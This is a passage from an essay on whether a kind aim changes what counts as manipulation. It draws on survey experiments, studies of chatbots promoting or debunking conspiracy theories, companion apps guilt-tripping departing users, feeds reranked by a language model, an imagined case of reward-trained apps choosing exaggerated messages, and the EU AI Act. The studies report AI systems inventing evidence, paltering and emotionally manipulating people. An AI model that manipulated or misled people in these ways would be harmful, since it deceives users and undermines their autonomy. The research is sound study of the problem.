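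An influencer's intentions can also affect how much people blame the person influenced. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, asked 78 Americans about hungry workers who raid a village and kill people after their government has destroyed the country's food stores. Some read that the government had destroyed the stores to provoke an attack, and others that it had done so by accident while trying to make the country richer. The workers knew nothing about the government's plans in either story, but participants blamed them less when the government had intended the attack (an average rating of 4.35, compared with 5.32).

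In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always had the evil plan, but the workers raided either the intended village or a different one. People blamed the workers slightly less when they raided the intended village (3.89 versus 4.27). A later experiment traced the effect to people's impression that the government was controlling the workers.

Phillips and Shaw didn't ask whether the government manipulated anyone, and none of these governments provoked an attack for a good reason. But their second experiment suggests that what matters is whether people do what the influencer intended. The worried brother intended his sister to stay as much as the one who wanted a babysitter did. If the finding applies to the brothers, people should see her as equally under her brother's control in both cases.

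### What ordinary usage can settle

The ordinary use of a word is evidence about the concept it expresses. If almost everybody said that the worried brother manipulated his sister, a philosopher who denied it would need to explain why. But usage doesn't settle what manipulation is. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk doubt how much we can infer from surveys of laypeople, especially if manipulation turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. They also admit that philosophers' intuitions may be peculiar to rich, educated, Western societies, and that surveying a wider range of people could help correct this.

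There is a similar dispute over whether people's moral views about the chairman are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action or distort how people apply it. Frank Hindriks holds that acting intentionally is a matter of the agent's own frame of mind, and he thinks an account that includes the observer's values revises the concept. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argues that we can't tell what such experiments show about a concept until philosophers agree on what it takes to have a concept, and he doubts that they will.

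If someone ran the missing experiment and found that people called the selfish brother a manipulator much more often than the worried one, this might mean that kindness makes an influence less manipulative, or that people are reluctant to use an accusing word about someone they like. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could also ask whether each brother deceived his sister, whether he did anything wrong, and whether he should have tried telling her the truth first. If people's answers about deception and honesty were the same for both brothers and only their use of the word "manipulated" differed, the word would be a poor guide to the concept.

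### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Researchers can set an AI system's aim themselves. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others. In the first three experiments, the chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another AI system checked its claims.

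| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard version | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so arguing against them usually moved people towards the truth. Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a theory.

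People could not easily tell from their impressions of the chatbot when it was misleading them, and nobody seems to have minded until the researchers told them. In the first two experiments, they found it about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and more informative and less adversarial when it promoted the theory.

The chatbot used broadly the same technique whether it argued for or against a theory, presenting a large number of apparent facts. It made more false claims when promoting a theory, but it also made some when arguing against one. On Noggle's view, a human who knowingly invented evidence against a false theory would be a manipulator, like the friend with the story about contaminated tobacco.

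Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly weakened the arguments against it. In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. This matters for the evaluation question because someone who wants to lead others to the truth may have an honest method that works about as well as a dishonest one, and then the good aim is a poor excuse for dishonesty. But not everyone who lies out of kindness has such an alternative. For example, the nurse whose patient asks after her dead husband has no comforting facts to offer about where he is.

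Accurate claims could still mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Noggle's charity does the same when it leaves out its overheads. Checking each sentence separately wouldn't reveal paltering.

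In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 1,272 people one of four newer models and allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 both raised and lowered people's belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. When the models were told to promote a theory, the share of false claims ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5.2 to 88.6% for Gemini. So we can't infer which technique a system will use from the aim someone has given it.

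Arguing against some conspiracy theories can also reduce belief in others. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), some people talked to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. After the second attempt, their odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it were about half those of people in the control groups. They may have learned to weigh such theories better. But in Costello and colleagues' first experiment, promoting one theory also increased belief in others, so an effect that spreads to other theories isn't a sign that people have understood anything.

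### Calmer and angrier feeds

A social media feed can influence people without arguing with them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered posts on X for people who had agreed to install a browser extension. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

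A language model picked out political posts that expressed several attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts lower in some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. In all, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points in the first group and rose by about five in the second. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users "basically" couldn't notice the reranking, and stressed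 that the team hadn't removed any posts.

If a platform did this without telling anyone, it would be manipulation in both directions on the hidden-influence view, since wanting less hatred doesn't make the reranking easier to notice. Noggle's 1996 test could separate the two, because an engineer who pushes hostile posts down because she thinks they get more attention than they deserve is trying to correct people's attention, while one who pushes them up to make people angrier than he thinks they should be is manipulating them. The experiment can't settle which view is right, but it shows that they give different answers about something a platform could easily do.

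The two changes differed in method and size. To make feeds calmer, the extension moved about 85 posts a day down each person's feed, which cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. To make feeds angrier, it inserted about 11 posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. So the technique was the same only if we describe it loosely as reordering a feed.

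The researchers varied their immediate aim but not their final one. Piccardi and colleagues wanted to find out how hostile posts affect people, whichever way they moved the posts, and Costello and colleagues wanted to learn how persuasive chatbots are. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether a kind final aim matters when the immediate aim stays the same, as it does with the two brothers.

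### Counting tactics apart from their effect

Researchers can record which tactics a chatbot uses and separately measure how much it influences people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studied 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority as they appeared, and explained what hidden incentive each might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective.

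The chatbot had the same aim in both groups, so if an attempt is enough to count as manipulation, it manipulated everyone. If manipulation also requires an effect, the labels prevented much of it. Measuring only the shift in beliefs would make the chatbot seem much less manipulative towards people who had the labels, when the main difference was that the labels had warned them.

Counting tactics avoids this problem but runs into Noggle's objection to defining manipulation by a list of techniques. Suppose an AI guide tells a man who hasn't had a drink for a month that he has done brilliantly. A detector might label this flattery, but he may deserve the praise. Every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful objective, so we can't tell how people would respond to such labels on a chatbot with a good one. People who saw the labels did think the chatbot less well-intentioned, but the interface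 also showed them the chatbot's incentives, so they may have been reacting to those rather than to the tactics.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A different aim can also lead to a different technique. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps that offer AI friends, partners or emotional support. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Two people then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something the user would miss.

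In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative by this standard, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies were manipulative. The researchers had predicted this because the other apps make more money when people stay longer.

One wellness app is limited evidence. Flourish also differed from the other apps in having no premium add-ons, and several of the others offer many characters, some made by users. The audit doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Even with a kind purpose, Flourish might have manipulated users if its makers had trained it, like the craving app, to increase completed sessions.

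Flourish didn't send any guilt trips, so the comparison also doesn't show that a good aim stops a guilt trip from being manipulation. It suggests only that developers who want to help people may build apps without guilt trips. Those apps could manipulate less even if the developer's aim has no place in the definition of manipulation.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a friendly farewell, and 3.6 after the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. People who got the second reply stayed out of curiosity, while needier or more forceful replies provoked some people to write back in anger. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages for any of the tactics.

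In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a companion app from an invented company. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But the promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, didn't make them significantly more likely to want to leave the app, criticise it to others or hold the company liable. As in Dekker's survey, people could see something as manipulative without objecting to it much.

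None of these people read that the companion was trying to help. Suppose Flourish told a user who was signing off that it had one more thing to say, then gave her a number to call if she felt worse in the night. Some people might still find the teasing manipulative, because the app could have given her the number right away.

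## A recommender and a guide that use one technique: a worked example

This case and its numbers are imaginary. Maya is forty. Her parents are seventy and healthy, and they live three hours away, so she sees them about four times a year. She has a video app and an AI guide on her phone, and both have all this information. She has also told the guide that she wants to write to her parents more often.

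At 11 p.m., when Maya is tired, both apps remind her that time with loved ones is short. The video app, an engagement recommender, then offers her another video. The guide offers her a ten-minute exercise, working on a letter to her parents. Klenk's 2021 article *Online manipulation* briefly compares notifications from Headspace and social media in a similar way.

Each app can send one of three versions, and each version works equally well for both:

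| Version | Message | People who accept the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Time with the people you love is short." | 20% |
| Vivid but proportionate | "If your parents live to 85, you have about sixty visits left." | 30% |
| Exaggerated | "This may be the last year you have with them." | 45% |

The exaggerated version is literally true, because anyone may die within a year, but it makes a small risk sound urgent. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, gives a similar example in a blog post about nudges. Telling people that something doubles their risk of a stroke may scare them, even if it raises the risk only from 0.001% to 0.002%.

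### What each app would send

Suppose each app scores 1 whenever a user accepts, whether by watching a video or starting a letter. The average score per message is then 0.20 for the plain version, 0.30 for the vivid one and 0.45 for the exaggerated one. If engineers train both apps to increase this score, both will send the exaggerated version, even though getting people to start letters is a kinder objective than getting them to watch videos.

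Now suppose the engineers give each app a penalty, *p*, every time it sends the exaggerated version. That version is then worth 0.45 − *p*, while the vivid one is still worth 0.30. Once *p* is more than 0.15, both apps switch to the vivid version.

The problem gets worse if the guide's makers care more about the letters. If they think a letter is worth 3, the vivid version scores 0.90 and the exaggerated one 1.35, so the penalty now has to be more than 0.45 to change the guide's choice. A penalty of 0.20 would stop the recommender from exaggerating but not the guide.

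To choose a penalty, the makers have to decide how bad exaggerating is. If an app sends the exaggerated version to 1,000 people, 450 accept, compared with 300 for the vivid version. The app therefore exaggerates to nearly seven people for each extra acceptance. If a letter is worth 1, makers who set the penalty above 0.15 per exaggerated message are judging that one more letter doesn't justify exaggerating to that many people.

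A kind objective can change the choice of message if it measures more than acceptances. Perhaps frightened people write worse letters and then sleep badly, so that their letters do only 60% as much good as calm people's. The exaggerated version is then worth 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the guide prefers the vivid one. But if frightened people's letters do more than two-thirds as much good, the guide goes back to exaggerating.

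Wilkinson's post suggests another design. He thinks officials who require a cooling-off period for purchases aren't manipulating anyone if they don't mind whether people keep the goods, because they aren't trying to control the decision. A guide could get the same credit whether Maya wrote a letter or decided to go to bed. Frightening her into writing would then earn it no extra credit, but most people who build such a guide probably want her to write.

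### The same message under each test

Suppose neither company uses a penalty. A language model drafted the three versions, the software chose the one that the most people accepted, and nobody at either company has asked whether that version exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour.

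Maya accepts the offer because she is suddenly afraid for her parents. She would have ignored the vivid version. In the table, "recommender" and "guide" include the people who made them, because several of the tests require someone with an aim.

| Test | Recommender | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead her astray | Unclear: nobody has considered whether her fear would be excessive | Unclear, for the same reason |
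| Renzo's interference with her response to reasons | Unclear: nobody clearly meant to interfere | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Barnhill's self-interest clause | Manipulation: a fear that keeps tired people watching is typically bad for them | Probably not: a fear that gets people to write to their parents typically does them some good |
| Goodin's deception against her will | Manipulation, if she would rather have gone to sleep | Unclear: it misleads her, but into doing something she wants to do |
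| Hanna's worse deliberation | Manipulation: the company meant to use an emotional message, and it makes her judge the danger badly | Manipulation, for the same reason |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation: she doesn't know that the app chose this wording because it moves the most people | Manipulation, for the same reason |
| Gorin's failure to track reasons | Manipulation: the company lets acceptance rates decide, whatever the state of her parents' health | Manipulation, for the same reason |
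| Mistake Account | Manipulation: she acts on an exaggerated sense of the danger | Manipulation, for the same reason |
| Recklessness or carelessness | Manipulation: the company wanted acceptances and didn't care whether the message showed her a reason | Manipulation, for the same reason |
| Cohen's list of signs | Closely resembles manipulation: it is hidden, plays on a weakness and serves the company | Resembles it a little less: the letter is for her sake and she wants to write it |

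The verdicts differ only under Barnhill's, Goodin's and Cohen's tests, where Maya's interests or wishes count. The guide does better under Barnhill's clause only if we describe the fear together with the letter it leads to, because an exaggerated fear for one's parents isn't typically good for anyone by itself.

The tests also give different counts of the people each app manipulates. Suppose everyone who would accept the vivid version would also accept the exaggerated one. Of the 450 who accept the exaggerated version, 300 would then have accepted without the exaggeration. On the Mistake Account, only the other 150 clearly count as manipulated, because the mistake changed what they did. On the carelessness test, the company acted manipulatively towards all 1,000, including the 550 who ignored the message. The company can calculate these totals from its trials without knowing which group Maya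 belongs to.

### Changing what the makers believe

Suppose a designer at the guide's company reads the exaggerated message, sees that it makes a small risk sound large, and keeps it because it gets letters written. The first two verdicts on the guide then change from unclear to manipulation. Noggle calls this benevolent instrumental manipulation, and the designer's kindness affects only whether the manipulation is justified. The other verdicts stay the same, though Cohen might see a closer resemblance to manipulation.

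The first two verdicts on the recommender are still unclear, because nobody at that company has read the message. So under the intention test, we can say that the kind company manipulates Maya but not that the selfish one does. This is awkward, since a company could avoid the charge by never checking what its software sends. The carelessness test seems better suited to companies, because not checking counts against them.

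Now suppose the designer sincerely thinks the message is proportionate. She lost both her parents suddenly and believes everyone should treat each year as possibly the last. The guide no longer manipulates Maya on Noggle's test, and probably not on Renzo's either. Hanna's test and the Mistake Account give the same results as before, because the designer's sincerity doesn't make Maya's fear more accurate.

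Sincerity isn't enough to pass the carelessness test either. The designer may believe that the message shows Maya a good reason to write and still have kept it only because 45% of people accept. Klenk suggests we could check for carelessness by modelling whether an influencer chooses a method that doesn't reveal reasons even when one that does is available. Here the designer could have used the message about sixty visits. If a higher score would have led her to use it, she was choosing by results.

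She might instead have rejected it because she thought a number as large as sixty would make Maya complacent. In that case she did care what Maya understood. But she also left out a fact that Maya would probably have thought important, because she feared it would mislead Maya, much as Anna did in Breakey's conversation about abortion. Breakey would probably call this manipulation even though it was sincere.

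Even if the recommender's makers also sincerely think the message is proportionate, they pass Noggle's test only if they sincerely think the feelings it raises are relevant to the user's decision. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to spend the holidays with. Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning a large lay-off, and Jack reminds her of this to bully her into visiting his family. Her anxiety may be entirely reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

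Similarly, the fear of losing her parents gives Maya a reason to write to them, but not to watch another video. To pass Noggle's test, the recommender's makers would have to believe that the fear is both proportionate and relevant to whether she should keep watching. It is hard to see how they could believe it is relevant. If they know it isn't and rely on it anyway, they manipulate her even though the message about sixty visits is accurate. The guide's makers could send her the same message without manipulating her.

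This isn't because the guide's makers are kind. If they used Maya's fear for her parents to get her to do stretches for her bad back, they would be doing what Jack did, though for her benefit. In a similar case from Klenk, Kelly thinks there are good reasons to vote for Joe Biden, but Bart is unable to understand them, so Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation, but Klenk isn't sure. The stretches are a clearer case of manipulation, because Maya could easily have understood that they would help her back.

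### If the exercise does harm

Suppose Maya writes about an old quarrel and her father is so hurt that he stops speaking to her. The guide's makers didn't foresee this. If it was bad luck, hardly any of the verdicts change. The case looks slightly more like manipulation on Cohen's list because the outcome was unwanted, but Barnhill's clause is about what typically happens, so one unlucky outcome doesn't change its verdict.

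If it turns out that letters written late at night in a fright usually upset families, the guide's influence becomes manipulation under Barnhill's clause. Goodin's test may also give a clearer result, since Maya presumably didn't want to write that kind of letter. The other tests never depended on the benefit, so the harm doesn't change their results, though it does make the influence worse. The makers would also be at fault in a new way if they learned about the harm and kept sending the message.

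### Asking in advance to be pushed

Suppose that before any of this, Maya has read how the guide chooses its messages, and she tells it that she always puts off writing and to frighten her if necessary. The influence is now much less hidden, and neither the push nor the letter is against her will. The guide therefore no longer manipulates her on Goodin's test, and probably doesn't on the hidden-influence view. It is also further from typical manipulation on Cohen's list.

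The other verdicts mostly stay the same. If Maya believes at 11 p.m. that her parents may well die this year, she is still mistaken, and a designer who knows this is still trying to mislead her. It makes sense to say the guide manipulates her at her own request. People manipulate themselves in a similar way when they set the kitchen clock ten minutes fast.

Consent would have the same effect on the verdicts for the recommender. Someone who dreads lying awake might ask a video app to do whatever it takes to keep her watching until she falls asleep. People are probably more willing to ask this of an app they think has a good aim, but the verdicts change because of the request, not the aim.

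Consent matters more to whether the influence is wrong. Wilkinson thinks people who agree to a nudge may still be manipulated, but "their autonomy remains unviolated", and that manipulating them may not be even slightly wrong. He says he would have been glad of a pension scheme that enrolled him automatically, because he worked for eight years before joining one.

Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, write that people can't consent to covert influence. Maya indeed can't consent to a particular message if she doesn't know how it is influencing her. But she can agree to a kind of influence without knowing when it will come, much as someone can tell her friends that she would love a surprise party.

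Maya's consent covers only what she asked for, help with writing letters, so the guide can't use the same fear to get her to renew her subscription. In his reply to Gibert, Parmer points out that letting someone into your house doesn't give them permission to destroy your property. He argues that people can likewise give up their claim not to be manipulated in a negotiation while keeping other claims, such as the claim to privacy. If the guide frightened Maya by bringing up something she had told it in confidence about her father's health, she could still complain about the breach of confidence.

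People also can't easily give informed consent to exaggeration without spoiling its effect. Dowding and Oprea, in a 2024 article, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. We could apply it here by imagining that the message ends with "We chose this wording because it frightens the most people." If acceptances fell from 45% to 30%, a third of them would have depended on people not knowing this. The guide would then do no better than with the vivid version. So the company may not be able to have both Maya's informed consent and the extra letters.

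Maya may also change her mind. If she replies "not tonight" at 11 p.m., this conflicts with her instruction from Sunday, when she may have meant the guide to ignore this kind of excuse. But a missed letter does little harm, and she may need to sleep, so the guide should normally accept her refusal. The answer might be different for someone like Tonya, who is in danger if she goes back to her partner.

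We may also need to know why Maya asked. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines someone who offers you an ornament because their family punished them whenever they wanted anything for themselves. They now genuinely want to give it away, but Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong to take it.

Pettigrew contrasts this with Holt, who gives in to unjust pressure to have a child and then, through looking after the child, comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective. Pettigrew thinks the difference lies in how much freedom people had to make up their own minds. Threats leave them little freedom, and one-sided information leaves them without other ways of thinking. Holt had to pay attention to the child but could still decide what to make of the experience.

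Pettigrew is writing about unjust social pressure, not apps, but Maya could face a similar problem. If she asked for the pushes after three months of messages about her parents' last year, the guide would have caused the fear behind her request, and her consent would count for less. It would count for more if she had written a few letters and found she liked it. A company that trained its guide to obtain consent would also have the same incentive to exaggerate as before. It would do better to ask her plainly before the guide tries to persuade her of anything.

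### Whether it is still the same technique

With the same message, one of the two systems can manipulate Maya while the other does not, under at least one of the tests, if:

- the makers of one know that the message exaggerates, and the makers of the other sincerely think it doesn't;
- the makers of one know that the fear is irrelevant to what they are offering, and the makers of the other rightly think it is relevant;
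- one company chose the message because it shows her a reason, and the other because it works;
- she asked one of them to push her, but not the other;
- the influence is typically bad for people in one case and good for them in the other.

A well-meaning company may be more likely to be on the better side of each of these differences, but it can be on the worse side of any of them. Some of the differences may also mean that the two systems aren't really using the same technique.

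When we describe a technique without its purpose, we still have to decide how much detail to include. If we describe it only as "reminding Maya that time is short", all three versions of the message use it, although one is misleading and the other two aren't. So the description should include the belief or emotion the message produces. The exaggerated version then uses a different technique from the vivid one. But when both apps send the exaggerated version, they still use the same technique, because they produce the same fear.

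The apps differ if we also include the decision that the fear is supposed to influence. Using Maya's accurate fear for her parents to get her to write to them is different from using it to get her to watch a video, just as reminding Jill about the lay-offs would be different if she and Jack were discussing whether to buy a car. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It would remain even if the guide's makers wanted Maya to write letters only because people who write letters renew their subscriptions.

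It makes sense to end our description of the technique at the decision. If we also included the company's final aim, no selfish influencer could use the same technique as a kind one. We could then no longer ask whether a good aim changes what the same technique is, because our description would already have determined the answer.

Noggle's therapist and the brewer likewise do the same thing only if we describe it loosely, as conditioning, because they produce different desires. On Noggle's test, though, two companies can produce exactly the same fear and still get different verdicts, because only one of them sincerely thinks the fear is justified.

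Klenk says it is still an open question how to tell means of influence apart, and his own definition depends on the answer. If we describe the guide's method as reminding Maya of her parents, its makers may have chosen it because it shows her a reason to write. If we describe it as telling her that this may be their last year, they kept it because more people accepted. The second description seems better, because the makers were choosing among three reminders, not deciding whether to remind her at all. In general, we should describe a technique in enough detail to distinguish it from the influencer's other options.

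The same message can also work differently on different people. Wilkinson's water bill in New Zealand tells him how much water an average family uses. Some people who see that they use more may cut down to fit in, but he looked for a leak, found one and stopped it. If a technique includes how it works on a person, the water company used one technique on him and another on his neighbours, even though it sent them all the same bill. It is fairer to judge the company by how it could expect the bill to work on most people. But if Maya wants to know whether an app manipulated her, how the message worked on her matters more.

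## What laws and AI companies' rules look at: aim, technique or effect

If Maya lives in the European Union and thinks one of her apps manipulated her, the law that fits her complaint most closely is the AI Act of 2024. Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative AI systems, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the ban down into four conditions, all of which a system has to meet:

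1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A kind aim can't prevent any of the first three conditions from being met. It can help prevent the fourth from being met, but only by making serious harm less likely.

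### "Purposefully" and "the objective, or the effect"

The Act doesn't define "purposefully", though the word suggests that a company's intentions will be decisive. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it to techniques that are "designed or objectively aim to influence" people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

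On the Commission's reading, the rule can apply even if nobody intended harm or manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques win approval from the people who rate its answers, as happened with Williams and colleagues' therapist chatbot. The Commission excludes incidental manipulative behaviour, provided the company has taken suitable precautions where serious harm is likely.

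The objective in the third condition is to distort behaviour, which is different from the influencer's final aim. The company that built the system, the company using it or the system itself may have this objective. The European Commission distinguishes it from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use described in the company's instructions, marketing and technical documents. For the craving app, the intended purpose would be helping people to drink less, but the app could still have the objective of distorting their decisions.

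The words "or the effect" mean that even this objective isn't required. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques and to cover effects as well as objectives. Researchers proposed that year defining the Act's terms by a system's incentives, intent and covertness, three of Carroll and colleagues' four axes, but the final Act contains no such definitions. If regulators had been required to show intent, they would have faced all the difficulties of determining an AI system's aim.

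Under the Act, a system distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A chatbot that gets a smoker to quit by lying to him about contaminated tobacco does this, however much good quitting does him. True statements can distort behaviour too. The guidelines cite a consumer case in which the Court of Justice accepted that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in the wrong way. Telling Maya that this may be the last year she has with her parents might therefore count, even though it is true.

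Regulators normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its messages too closely to individuals for an average to be useful, they may look at the effect on particular people instead. They can act before anyone has changed their behaviour if there is good evidence that the technique can change it.

The influence also doesn't have to be hidden. *Recital 29*, one of the passages explaining the Act's purpose, includes techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". If Janice's father had been a chatbot, her being able to see what he was doing wouldn't have exempted him from the ban.

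### When serious harm is likely

Most well-meant manipulation falls outside the ban because of the fourth condition, which concerns significant harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and it may fall on someone other than the user. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually aren't enough. It also matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

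The guidelines describe several systems that have good aims:

| System | What it does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being chatbot | Gets some users to exercise to excess, without rest or water | Banned | It could cause a heart attack, and the company hasn't taken proper precautions |
| Stop-smoking chatbot | Uses subliminal techniques to help users quit | Not banned | The discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it |
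| Language course | Uses subliminal techniques to speed up learning | Not banned | It works openly and users freely agree to it |
| Security training | Sends fake phishing messages to people who don't know they are fake | Not banned | The deception is brief and useful, and does no serious harm |
| Psychological treatment | Uses subliminal techniques on patients | Not banned | It follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent |

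The first two chatbots have the same final aim of making their users healthier, but get opposite results. The makers of the well-being chatbot may not have intended anyone to exercise dangerously, but the Commission says this wouldn't excuse them.

The stop-smoking chatbot appears in a part of the guidelines about "manipulative, deceptive and exploitative" systems that aren't likely to cause significant harm. So the Commission seems to accept that the chatbot manipulates people, and to use the benefit only to explain why the law allows this. In the philosophers' terms, the benefit bears on the evaluation question, not the identification question. By contrast, Barnhill's clause about self-interest makes a similar consideration part of the test for whether an influence is manipulation.

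The Commission isn't entirely consistent about this. It adds that the stop-smoking chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence people "beyond promoting healthy habits", but a subliminal technique is itself a hidden attempt to influence them. If a tobacco company used the same technique to sell cigarettes, nobody would say that it made no hidden attempts to influence people beyond promoting smoking. The chatbot's good aim seems to have made its method look more open than it is.

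Under these rules, one exaggerated message at 11 p.m. from either of Maya's apps probably wouldn't break the ban. The recommender would be more likely to break it if it kept her awake night after night, since harm can build up over time. The craving app could be at greater risk than either of them. If it tells people with a drinking problem that they have earned a beer, serious harm is easy to foresee, and makers who never read its messages could hardly claim to have taken proper precautions.

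### Persuasion, consent and treatment

The ban doesn't apply to what the European Commission calls "lawful persuasion". A system may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it has to be open about its objectives, give relevant and accurate information and help people judge that information for themselves. This would protect an honest appeal on behalf of starving children, even if it upset people and got them to donate money they would otherwise have kept.

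The Commission does consider the influencer's final aim when it says that manipulation "often aims at benefitting the manipulator" at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This is a reasonable description of typical cases, but it would be a poor test, because someone who lies out of kindness also shares the other person's interests, and a salesman may use honest arguments for his own benefit. The word "often" suggests that the Commission doesn't intend it as a test.

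*The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), from the law firm blog Privacy World, goes further. It interprets the guidelines as banning manipulation only when a company intends to cause significant harm, which could mean that a company may manipulate users for the users' own benefit. This interpretation is mistaken, because under both *Recital 29* and the guidelines, the company doesn't need to have intended the harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulation. Manipulation meant to benefit users is often permitted in practice, but that depends on what is likely to happen to them, not on what the company wants for them.

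"Permitted" is also too strong, because other laws still apply. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces to mislead people. A guide that frightened Maya into renewing her subscription might break consumer law even if renewing left her better off.

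Under the recital, the ban shouldn't affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness, if it is lawful and meets medical standards. Those standards include, for example, explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. Noggle's therapist could therefore use an AI system to weaken a patient's craving for alcohol. Her exemption would depend on professional rules and the patient's agreement, which a regulator can check, rather than on her good intentions.

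An app that offers emotional support without claiming to treat anything can fall between these categories, a problem one EU member state raised during the Act's first annual review. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that self-help chatbots must follow the rules for medical devices if they meet the definition of one, and that the most harmful of the others may already be banned. The Commission decided to monitor the rest, along with AI companions. Calling an app a well-being tool may therefore spare its makers the strict medical rules, but it doesn't give them the protection for medical treatment.

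### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the ban on manipulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this in a marked-up text. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most member states at the relevant meeting had told the Commission that they saw no need yet to change the list of bans.

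The amendment did add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, these bans start on 2 December 2026 and the 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

The new bans show that lawmakers can make purpose decisive. Someone who uses such a system breaks the bans only by using it "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". The purpose that counts is the immediate aim, so a man who makes a sexual image of his ex-girlfriend without her consent can't defend himself by saying he hoped it would help him get over her.

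Another part of Article 5 comes closer to allowing a practice because its final aim is good. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, but makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers wrote no similar exception for manipulation meant to help people.

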